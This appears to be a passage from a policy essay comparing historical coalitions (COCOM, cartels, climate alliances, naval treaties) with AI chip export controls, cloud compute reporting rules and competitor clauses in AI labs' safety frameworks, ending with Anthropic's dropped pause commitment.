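One reason was that companies had cheated, while the member governments still wanted the controls. Japan and Norway strengthened their export laws after the disclosure, according to a US government paper in the CIA's files (1987). If the Japanese government had approved the sale because it no longer believed in the embargo, the other members would have had a much more serious problem. No American regulation could have replaced Japan's cooperation. A speaker at the Heritage Foundation pointed out that the United States had no direct way to stop Toshiba before the sale, however strict American controls were.

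The United States could also put pressure on its allies because Congress was considering bills to punish Toshiba and Kongsberg, and Toshiba sold a great deal in America. According to a text from the Reagan Library (1987), the Reagan administration argued that the real problem was weak national export controls, which allied governments had a duty to fix. Congress was not fully satisfied, and in 1988 it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years.

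The members also changed the terms. Europeans had long complained that COCOM restricted outdated equipment. The scandal at first hurt their case by taking momentum from people in Washington who wanted looser controls (Multinational Monitor, 1987). But in January 1988 the members agreed to enforce the rules more strictly and to shorten the list of controlled goods (Tech Insider's *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*). This gave Washington better enforcement and its allies fewer restrictions. The banking alliance, by contrast, offered its members easier terms when their main worry was something else.

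COCOM's members closed it on 31 March 1994 because its target, the Soviet Union, had dissolved a little over two years earlier, not because a member had cheated. They kept its control list in force until they set up a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to Wikipedia's *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*.

The embargo survived the Toshiba sale, but nobody could get the machines back from the Soviet shipyard. Nobody would be able to take back a leaked AI model either.

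### What ends price cartels

Five coalitions are too few to show how often each cause occurs, but economists have studied hundreds of price cartels.

Cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's review lasted five years on average, but their durations varied widely. The averages in the studies they compare range from 3.7 to 10 years. In one sample from the 1990s, many cartels lasted only a year, and about twice as many lasted between four and six. This suggests that some cartels never really worked, while others got through the difficult early period and became fairly stable.

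Levenstein and Suslow compare why international cartels ended, using a sample of 71 from 1920 to 1939. Outside shocks, mainly the Second World War, ended 42% of them. Cheating and disagreement ended 24%, antitrust cases 18% and new entrants 16%. The category "cheating and disagreement" is unhelpful here because it combines secret cheating with open disputes over shares.

In detailed case studies of 50 cartel episodes across 19 industries, the entry of new competitors ended just over a third of the episodes and bargaining problems ended about a quarter. War ended 15% and legal action a little over 10%. Cheating ended only three episodes.

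Antitrust authorities seem much more important in recent data. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels convicted by American or European authorities since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and almost 80% ended when antitrust authorities intervened. Only six broke up mainly because of cheating. Competition from outside suppliers ended some, including the vitamin B6 cartel, which gave up in 1994 after Chinese producers' market share rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993.

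The 80% figure probably overstates how often the law was the underlying cause. Authorities reduce or waive the penalty for a cartel member that confesses, so a member that already wants to leave has good reason to confess. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc belonged to cartels in methionine, a feed additive, and methylglucamine. When prosecutors caught it in a third cartel, it confessed to the one in methionine, which no longer had much effect on prices because a growing competitor had refused to join. It did not mention the methylglucamine cartel, whose two members controlled the whole world market.

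Some members of the climate alliances may also have used antitrust law as a convenient reason to leave. Wells Fargo dropped its own climate target soon after leaving, which a bank concerned only about the legal risk would not have needed to do. But political pressure could have caused both decisions, so this is far from proof.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* also found that a cartel was less likely to break up if it had a plan for compensating members whose sales fell short of their agreed share. About a third had one. In the citric acid cartel, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy from a company that had sold less than its quota, and it had to do so the following year. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, but this may be because cartels in trouble have more cheating to punish. The finding is also consistent with the repeated game described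 earlier, where a threat that works never has to be carried out.

### Are the cartels that got caught typical?

Most of this evidence comes from cartels that authorities discovered, and these could have lasted longer or shorter than the rest. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, show that there need not be any bias. Suppose every cartel has a 10% chance of collapsing each year and, if it doesn't collapse, an 8% chance of discovery. It then gets through the year with this probability:

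0.90 × 0.92 ≈ 0.83

A cartel has about a 17% chance of ending in any year, so the average cartel lasts about six years (1/0.17). Authorities catch the same proportion of cartels at every age, so the ones they catch are a fair sample.

Because real cartels differ, the discovered ones may not have typical lifespans. They will have lasted unusually long if fragile cartels collapse before anyone notices them, or an unusually short time if the longest-lived cartels are also the best at hiding. Harrington and Wei estimate that this bias is modest, and their corrected figure is also a 17% chance each year of collapse or discovery.

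This gives a rough check on the guess that each coalition member stays with probability 0.95 a year. The cartels in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* averaged about seven members. If a seven-member cartel ended as soon as one member left, a 17% yearly risk of ending would mean that each member stayed with probability of about 0.97 a year. That is close to the guess, but the calculation ignores cartels that continue after a member leaves, and prosecutors, who often end a cartel for everyone at once.

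Legal cartels avoid the problem of discovery. *Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) studies Finnish manufacturing from 1951 to 1990, when firms could register a cartel with the government. It estimates that a cartel had about an 88% chance of continuing from one year to the next and lasted 8.5 years on average. The illegal cartels in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* lasted nearly as long, so the comparison is not strong evidence that legal permission adds two or three years to the life of a coalition.

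Researchers also disagree about what happens after one member leaves. *When Do Firms Leave Cartels?* (Hellwig and Hüschelrath, 2018) followed 615 firms in 114 cartels that the European Commission had convicted. Firms were more likely to leave if others had already left, and these exits made the cartel more likely to break down. *Membership, Stability and Internal Institutions in European Cartels* (Havell, 2015) found instead that cartels with more entry and exit were less likely to break down. The firms that left were mostly small members of large cartels, which may explain part of the difference. Losing Cedar, which has 10,000 idle chips, would likewise affect a coalition differently from losing Alder.

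### Which causes recur

| Coalition | First to leave | What followed | Main cause of its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net-Zero Insurance Alliance | Munich Re, March 2023 | Membership fell from 30 to 14 by June 2023. | Legal and political pressure |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Goldman Sachs began the exodus in December 2024 | Five more big US banks left within about a month, and the alliance closed in October 2025. | Legal and political pressure |
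| GARM | Nobody | It closed two days after X sued. | The cost of a lawsuit |
| Washington naval limits | Japan, by notice in December 1934 | The treaty ended for all five members in December 1936. | A change in power and ambition |
| COCOM | Nobody, though firms broke its rules | Members tightened enforcement and continued until 1994. | Its target, the Soviet Union, dissolved |

Outside pressure is the most common cause of breakup, both in these cases and among recent cartels. It can reach many members at once, so having more members than the coalition needs provides little protection. A pact among AI labs would face the same kind of legal risk under antitrust law. Government support would help, but GARM's experience suggests that a private company that can afford a lawsuit could still disrupt the pact.

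Shifts in power matter most when an agreement fixes each member's share. In the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, Japan accepted three-fifths of the capital ship tonnage allowed to Britain or the United States, and it rejected that ratio twelve years later. Cartels have similar disputes over quotas. An AI agreement that kept labs or countries in their current order would suit the leader, but a fast-growing member would have more reason each year to reopen the terms.

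Cheating did not end any of the five coalitions, and it ended few of the cartels in the case studies. Levenstein and Suslow found that successful cartels invest heavily in monitoring, which may be why cheating so rarely destroys them. A single secret breach also does limited harm to a cartel, because the other members lose only some sales. The Toshiba sale did more lasting damage, and a secret training run could do even more.

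The five cases differ from the cartels mainly in how much they encouraged new entrants. A price cartel attracts them by keeping prices high. An insurer outside the climate alliance could perhaps pick up a few coal mines as customers, but the members did not leave the market open to it. An AI slowdown would be more like a cartel, because people who wanted a better model than the members were selling would have reason to look elsewhere. The climate alliances never had to deal with new entrants, so they probably make the problem look less serious than it would be for AI.

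The climate pledges also required much less of their members at first than a delay would require of a lab, because the main deadline was 2050. A bank that left gained some legal safety but no lead over the banks that stayed, whereas a lab that left a slowdown would gain a lead. The alliances broke even though members had so little to gain by leaving, which is a bad sign for a slowdown.

Members of the climate alliances, however, also had little to gain by staying. Munich Re could pursue its own climate targets without caring much whether Zurich had the same ones. A lab in a stag hunt would care a great deal whether its rivals slowed down, which could make a slowdown more durable than a climate alliance.

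COCOM was closer to an agreement to withhold chips than to an agreement to slow down. Its members restricted what a common opponent could buy but could keep developing the same technology themselves. The naval treaties were closer to a slowdown, in which rivals each restrict themselves. The treaties show that rivals can accept limits on their most important weapons for more than a decade, but that such limits are unlikely to last once a major member wants a different balance.

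## Chip export controls and cloud access

COCOM needed its members' agreement to restrict exports, but on 7 October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to AI chips without waiting for other countries to agree. Its new rules required an American licence to sell China the most powerful AI processors, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, or to supply equipment to its most advanced chip factories. They also barred American citizens and residents from helping those factories without a licence. The Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it worked out what the rules meant.

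The United States needed little help from other countries to restrict chip sales to China, because Nvidia and AMD are American. Chip-making machines were harder to restrict. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research are strong in tools that deposit and etch thin layers of material, but the Dutch company ASML leads in lithography, and Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with the Americans at several other steps. If the Netherlands and Japan had kept selling freely, American toolmakers would have lost customers to foreign rivals, and China could have bought substitutes for many of the American machines.

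### What the Netherlands and Japan wanted

Under American pressure, the Dutch government had kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. The 2022 dispute was over older immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, which can still print fairly advanced chips if a factory exposes each layer several times. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the Netherlands would not copy the American measures one for one. Her government wanted to assess the security risks and issue the licences itself. Japan had more reason to fear retaliation because its manufacturers rely on Chinese minerals. Its rules covered 23 kinds of equipment and did not name China.

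The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on export controls in January 2023. Japan's controls began that July and the Dutch ones in September, almost eleven months after the American ones. Chinese factories used the time to buy equipment, and China's share of ASML's revenue rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024, though part of the increase came from earlier orders that ASML had lacked the capacity to fill. China also began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, so the fear of retaliation had some basis.

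In return for agreeing to export restrictions, the Dutch seem to have received control over licensing rather than money. In October 2023, Washington began requiring US licences for two older ASML immersion lithography models that the Dutch rules left out. A year later, the Netherlands brought both models under Dutch licences, and ASML no longer had to apply to Washington for them. When the United States tightened its equipment rules again in December 2024, it exempted Dutch and Japanese suppliers from the part covering foreign-made machines.

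### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

That part was a version of the *foreign direct product rule*, which lets the United States control goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI processor and asks TSMC to make it in Taiwan. The chip never enters the United States, but TSMC's production lines include American tools, and the designer probably used American software. If the chip is powerful enough and the buyer is headquartered in China, US law treats the sale much like an American export, so TSMC needs a licence from the Commerce Department.

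If TSMC sold the chip without a licence, the US government could fine it or bar American suppliers from dealing with it. TSMC could not run its factories for long without American parts and service, and most of its revenue comes from American customers. In 2020 the United States applied an earlier version of the rule to Huawei, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips within months.

The rule works only if TSMC knows who its customers really are. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made processor inside a Huawei AI product. TSMC had made matching chips for Sophgo, another Chinese designer, which denied dealing with Huawei. The Biden administration responded with stricter checks on orders from unfamiliar designers, but *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that the government was not fully enforcing them. A new American rule tightened these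 checks again in November 2026. It also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign-product rule for AI chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

### One state or three

Speed is the best argument for acting alone. The US rules of October 2022 took effect within two weeks, while allied controls took most of a year, which gave Chinese buyers time to stock up. A state acting alone also doesn't have to limit its rules to what its least willing partner will accept. Because nearly every advanced chip depends on American software and tools, the United States can get much of what a coalition would provide without anyone's consent.

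People who prefer the allied approach can reply that each time Washington blocks a foreign company's sale, that company has more reason to replace its American parts, which would weaken Washington's power to block later sales. ASML couldn't do this soon, since its extreme-ultraviolet light source comes from San Diego, but makers of simpler tools might. Washington also depends on foreign officials to inspect factories abroad and to stop local engineers from servicing old machines. A government that believes in a control will probably do this better than one acting under threat.

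An allied control could also outlast a change in American policy. The Dutch government has refused to license extreme-ultraviolet machines for China since 2019, through both the Trump and Biden administrations, while American policy on chips has been much less steady. The refusal might not survive an American request to drop it, because the Netherlands adopted it partly to please the United States, but the Dutch government would still have to make that decision separately.

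### Washington changes its mind

At first the United States only tightened its chip controls. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules by making weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800. The United States restricted those in October 2023, and Nvidia designed an even weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 too, which stopped its sales.

Three months later the administration said it would grant the licences after all. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China (AP, 2026). On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a far stronger chip. Sellers would pay a 25% charge, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. In January the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar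 chips case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Each chip had to pass through the United States for inspection on its way to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*.

The American controls measure a chip by its *total processing performance*, roughly the trillions of operations it does per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H20 scores 2,368 and the H200 scores 15,832. Within eight months, the government went from blocking the H20 to allowing the H200, which is almost seven times as powerful by this measure.

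Few H200s reached China at first, because Beijing delayed them. By May 2026 Washington had licensed the sale of several hundred thousand AI chips to Chinese buyers, including companies that the Pentagon lists as helping China's armed forces (ServerNews, *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba*, 2026). Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). In August China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Washington was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

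Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips. On 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

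A legal sale therefore needs consent from Washington, Nvidia and Beijing. If each independently had a 50% chance of agreeing in a given year, all three would agree only one year in eight, so sales look less likely than they would if American policy were the only obstacle. But Beijing's refusal is a poor backup for a safety lever, because China limits imports partly to give its own chipmakers customers. Keeping out American chips now therefore helps produce Chinese substitutes later.

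The earlier calculation used a 95% chance that a single actor keeps its lever each year. One government's record is too short to give a probability, but chip export controls do not look that dependable, since the government loosened them twice in the second half of 2025. The president decided that selling the chips was a better policy, so the controls weakened without anyone defecting or cheating.

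### Smuggled chips and Chinese ones

Some chips reach China whatever the policy is. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that the company's advanced AI chips had been smuggled into the country. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he insisted Nvidia had complied with export law and blamed buyers several sales down the chain, "our customers' customers' customer".

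Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. McGuire, citing the New York Times, says it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a change of ownership and about three weeks after the US government barred sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. At the end of that year it had $5.7 million in cash, no customers and no experience of running data centres. Alibaba then agreed to be its main customer, lenders provided billions of dollars, and Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. None of this required an American licence, because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

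Nvidia tried to inspect shipments to Megaspeed, which blocked some of the checks. Huang said the chips often sat in boxes at data centres for weeks or months, and that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, in June 2025 according to McGuire. McGuire writes that other Nvidia customers kept supplying Megaspeed, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker under US sanctions. Companies can sell to Aivres without a licence because the export rules don't cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

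Nvidia's no-sale list seems to have failed for the same reason as Birch and Cedar's refusal, since other suppliers could still sell.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. According to McGuire, senators pressed Huang for the number that went to Megaspeed but did not get it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled AI chips had reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even that middle estimate probably exceeds Nvidia's legal H200 sales in the autumn of 2026. But smuggled chips come in small batches, at high prices and without the maker's support, so they are worth less to a lab than the same number bought openly.

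Chinese chips are probably the larger long-term problem. James reports that domestic chips had already taken over much of the Chinese market by the time the H200 arrived. Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China* reports that DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to train and run on Huawei's processors, and that Alibaba said its own chips had reached mass production. Blockport is a weak source, and adapting a model to a chip doesn't show that a lab could train its best model entirely on that chip. Still, China does seem to be moving toward domestic chips.

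Export controls on chips depend on export controls on the machines that make them. Washington can block sales of Nvidia's chips to China by itself, but this matters less each year that Chinese factories make more and better chips of their own. How many they can make depends heavily on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. Washington needs the Netherlands and Japan to help restrict the machines, and South Korea, the home of SK Hynix and Samsung, to help restrict the memory.

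### Three bills

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three bills that would change who can undo these controls. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on 3 December for a group of bills that would restrict chip sales to China, and that committee members want them in the year-end defence bill. AP describes support for the AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts as bipartisan. McGuire expects Congress to pass three export-control measures by the end of the year, including AI Overwatch and MATCH. None was law when Huang testified.

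| Bill | What it would do | Whose cooperation would matter less |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | It would write limits on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. | The president's |
| MATCH Act | It would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, among other equipment. | The Dutch government's |
| Chip Security Act | It would require a way to check where exported chips are, and make sellers report diverted ones. | Customs officers' in transit countries |

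The MATCH Act would do the most to reduce dependence on allies, at least on paper. ASML would break American law if it sold China an immersion machine, even with the Dutch government's permission. But Washington would still need ASML to obey, and the Dutch could stop cooperating on matters the law doesn't cover, such as servicing by local engineers. If the Netherlands accepted earlier controls because it kept the licensing decision, taking that decision away might reduce the goodwill that made those controls work. China would probably also retaliate against the Netherlands, regardless of who made the decision.

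AI Overwatch would require a president who wanted to allow sales of Blackwell chips to persuade Congress first, though it would do nothing to bring in another country. As McGuire describes it, the limit covers Blackwell, which is newer than the H200, so it would guard against a future reversal but leave the H200 reversal in place.

### What a cloud provider can see

A Chinese lab that can't buy chips may be able to rent them. Scott said in his opening statement that there were reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Chips used this way never enter China, so a border check would not detect their use.

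One response is to make cloud providers identify their customers, as banks do. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that providers could secure the systems they host, keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules.

Suppose a company wants to rent 10,000 H200s for 30 days. The provider first checks the company's registration, its owners and the source of its money, and compares the names with government lists. Once the job starts, it records how many chips the customer uses and for how long, which it has to do anyway to send a bill. It can then estimate the size of the job. An H200 can do about 989 trillion operations a second at a precision that labs commonly use for training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is:

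10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

If the law required cloud providers to report jobs that reach the EU's compute threshold for the most advanced models, the provider would tell the government who the customer was and how much compute it had used. The government could then ask the customer about its safety measures or order the provider to stop the job.

The provider also has to work out whether the customer is training a model or just running one. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably do this with information they mostly already have. Chips in a training run exchange data constantly and stay busy for weeks, while the load on chips that answer users' questions tends to rise and fall over the day. But a provider normally needs access to the customer's code and data to tell what data the customer is training on or whether the customer has run a particular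 safety test.

The company could try to avoid these checks by renting 2,000 chips from each of five providers, using a different subsidiary each time, so that no provider would see a job above the threshold. A government that collected all five records might notice, but only if it knew that the subsidiaries had the same owner, which can be difficult to establish, as the Megaspeed case shows. A lab with its own data centres could also escape if the rules covered only rentals, so Heim and colleagues want the rules to apply to a company's use of its own chips as well.

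Omitting one provider from cloud controls matters more than omitting a minor toolmaker from lithography controls. A customer refused by one cloud provider can move its code and data to another within days, while a buyer refused by ASML would probably need many years to develop its own machine. Heim and colleagues say that success depends on adoption by many countries, since AI work would otherwise move to those with looser rules.

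### From identifying customers to licensing data centres

The United States came close to adopting such a scheme. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers report foreign customers that trained very capable models, and to have foreign resellers verify their customers' identities. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule covering both requirements, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order a year later.

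The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which would give the department clear authority over rented chips. In November, the administration went ahead with a regulation under its existing power over exports of the chips themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world if the sender knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. Exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns their customers.

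The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data centre that was already serving such companies when the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or it will face limits on future chip supplies. One that starts serving them later will also need a licence. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for recommending products and posts.

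"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance at one data centre, or across several that operate as a linked network. An H200 scores 15,832, so the limit is about 758 of them. At the same 40% efficiency, 758 H200s would need a little over a year to do 10²⁵ operations, which seems a reasonable limit. A lab that used just under the limit at each of 13 data centres that don't operate as a linked network would have enough chips to finish in about a month. But training one model across sites with slow links would be hard, and faster links might make the sites count as a linked network.

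A separate part of the regulation requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. The department also warns that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls on the chips they can receive. In effect, it is using the threat of penalties, rather than payments, to get host governments to help enforce the rule. Some may decide that hosting Chinese customers is worth the risk.

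This rule applies according to who the customer is, whereas the abandoned proposal depended on what the customer trains. It would not cover an American or European company that rented 100,000 chips for a dangerous training run. The rule is also easier to reverse than a law. Morrison Foerster calls some of the department's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so companies may fight those claims in court. A later administration could also withdraw the whole rule, as this one withdrew Biden's worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips.

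### When one supplier leaves

If the Dutch government let ASML sell extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, American and Japanese toolmakers would still be bound by their own governments' rules. But they would gain less by complying, since new Chinese factories would be buying equipment that they could not supply, and they would probably lobby for the same freedom. The export controls would eventually stop reducing the risk, because no other supplier's restraint could make up for ASML's. However, a Chinese factory would need a long time to install the machines and learn to use them well. Washington could use that time to block the light sources and parts that ASML gets from America, which would work as long as ASML still needs them.

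When a chip designer refuses to sell to China, it matters whether the refusal is voluntary or required by law. Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips to China in November 2026, but that did not bind AMD, whose chips come under the same licensing policy. AMD could therefore take some of the orders if Washington and Beijing let it, although a shortage of packaging at TSMC would limit how many. If the law required both companies to refuse, the US government could punish AMD for selling, and Nvidia would still be bound. But both companies could apply for licences as soon as the government changed the policy, as happened with the H200. The US government is therefore the pivotal member, and the one-departure test should start with it.

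Controls on cloud access would fail fastest. Suppose a Malaysian provider with 20,000 H200s secretly rented them all to a Chinese lab. The lab could do 10²⁵ operations in about 15 days, and possibly copy the trained model out of the data centre before anyone in Washington noticed. Other providers would still be bound by the controls, but they would lose any customer willing to move.

The November rule gives Washington a threat that Birch and Cedar never had against Alder. A provider that breaks the rule could lose access to American chips. That should deter a company that plans to grow and needs each new generation of Nvidia's products. It would matter much less to a company that expected to close after one lucrative contract, or one that could fill its next data centre with Huawei's processors.

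## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

In their safety policies, AI labs promise stronger safeguards, or delays, as their models become more dangerous. A lab that weakens its policy usually risks much less than a cloud provider that breaks the new American rule on rented chips, because the lab can rewrite its own policy, while the provider could lose its chip supply. Several of the largest companies now reserve the right to do less if a competitor is careless. That makes part of each of their policies a coalition lever rather than a single-actor one, even though each company makes its promises alone.

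Anyone judging a safety policy that depends on rivals needs to know which commitments the company will keep whatever its rivals do, and what a rival could do to release it from the others. They also need to know who decides that a rival has done this, and whether the company has to tell the public.

### What became of the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also agreed to set its own thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. The commitments included no exception for a company whose rivals ignored their promises, so one company's departure would not have released the others, but they also included no penalty for leaving.

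Most signatories published a framework. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research group GovAI, counted 13 organisations that had one by October 2025, 12 of which had signed in Seoul. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) had also signed, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) was still urging both to publish a full framework.

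Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all signed the AI safety commitments made in Seoul. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approaches a danger threshold.

Governments have made part of the publishing promise compulsory. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, the largest developers must publish a framework and follow it, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Some companies also write separate documents for regulators, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so a state can't necessarily enforce the promises in a company's better-known policy.

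### Five policies compared

Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies' frameworks include a comparison of their own models' risk with that of competitors' models, though Microsoft and Amazon only hint at it. Anthropic adopted a broad version of this comparison in October 2024, and the other five companies had followed by the end of April 2025. They may have copied one another or responded to the same competition. Either possibility is a reason not to assume that their policies will weaken independently of one another.

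| Company and date of text | Main duty | What a careless rival changes | Who decides | Must it tell the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Keep or improve its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and publish regular risk reports | These duties remain, but it has no duty to delay a more advanced model | The chief executive and a safety officer, plus the board and a trust if the comparison with rivals plays a major role | Yes, in a risk report |
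| OpenAI, April 2025 | Have sufficient safeguards before releasing a "High" capability model, and while developing a "Critical" one | It may lower its safeguards but must keep them stronger than the rival's | The chief executive or a delegate, though the board can reverse the decision | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Strengthen security and other safeguards as models reach critical capabilities | It may lower security if similar public models have weaker security | Unclear who could overrule the executives | Not under the competitor clause |
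| Meta, February 2025 | Stop developing a model with "critical" risk until it can reduce the risk | The model may no longer count as critical | Senior managers | Not under the competitor clause |
| xAI, 2025 | Test models against risk thresholds | Williams and colleagues list no competitor clause | No procedure links the thresholds to release decisions | No competitor clause to announce |

The Future of Life Institute reports that all five companies had published fuller frameworks by mid-2026, so Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have changed their wording since these versions.

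OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the most detailed conditions for lowering safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released or developed a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and share information to show that it is still more careful than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can decide without it.

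OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it gave a model its first "Critical" rating, for hacking ability, in *Path to Astra*. Constantin says OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% extra compute. A rival that skipped such monitoring could spend that compute on research or customers, which helps explain why companies want a way out of their safety commitments when others are less careful.

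In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others did the same. It removed that line in September but still argued that some safeguards do society little good unless the whole industry uses them.

Meta's dependence on rivals is easier to miss because it is part of a definition. A model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Suppose two companies each release a model that could help someone make the same weapon. If either model were unavailable, an attacker could use the other. Under a literal reading of the definition, neither model is critical, although the attack would be impossible if both companies withheld their models. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice, so Meta may not apply it this literally.

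xAI's safety policy has no competitor clause, but this does not mean that its promises are firmer. The Future of Life Institute found that nothing in xAI's procedures ties crossing a threshold to a decision about release, so such a clause would have little to relax.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to stop

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising not to train or release models above certain capability levels until it had the matching safeguards. The original version allowed Anthropic to make an exception because of competitors only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

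In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. If a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The promise to stop therefore already depended partly on what rivals did, though stopping was still the rule.

Anthropic dropped the general promise to stop in version 3.0 of its safety policy, on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide list on its own. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current policy.

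Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic had hoped that clear warnings would persuade governments and other labs to act, but this had mostly not happened. It also cited a report from the research institute RAND, which found that no company could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

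Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

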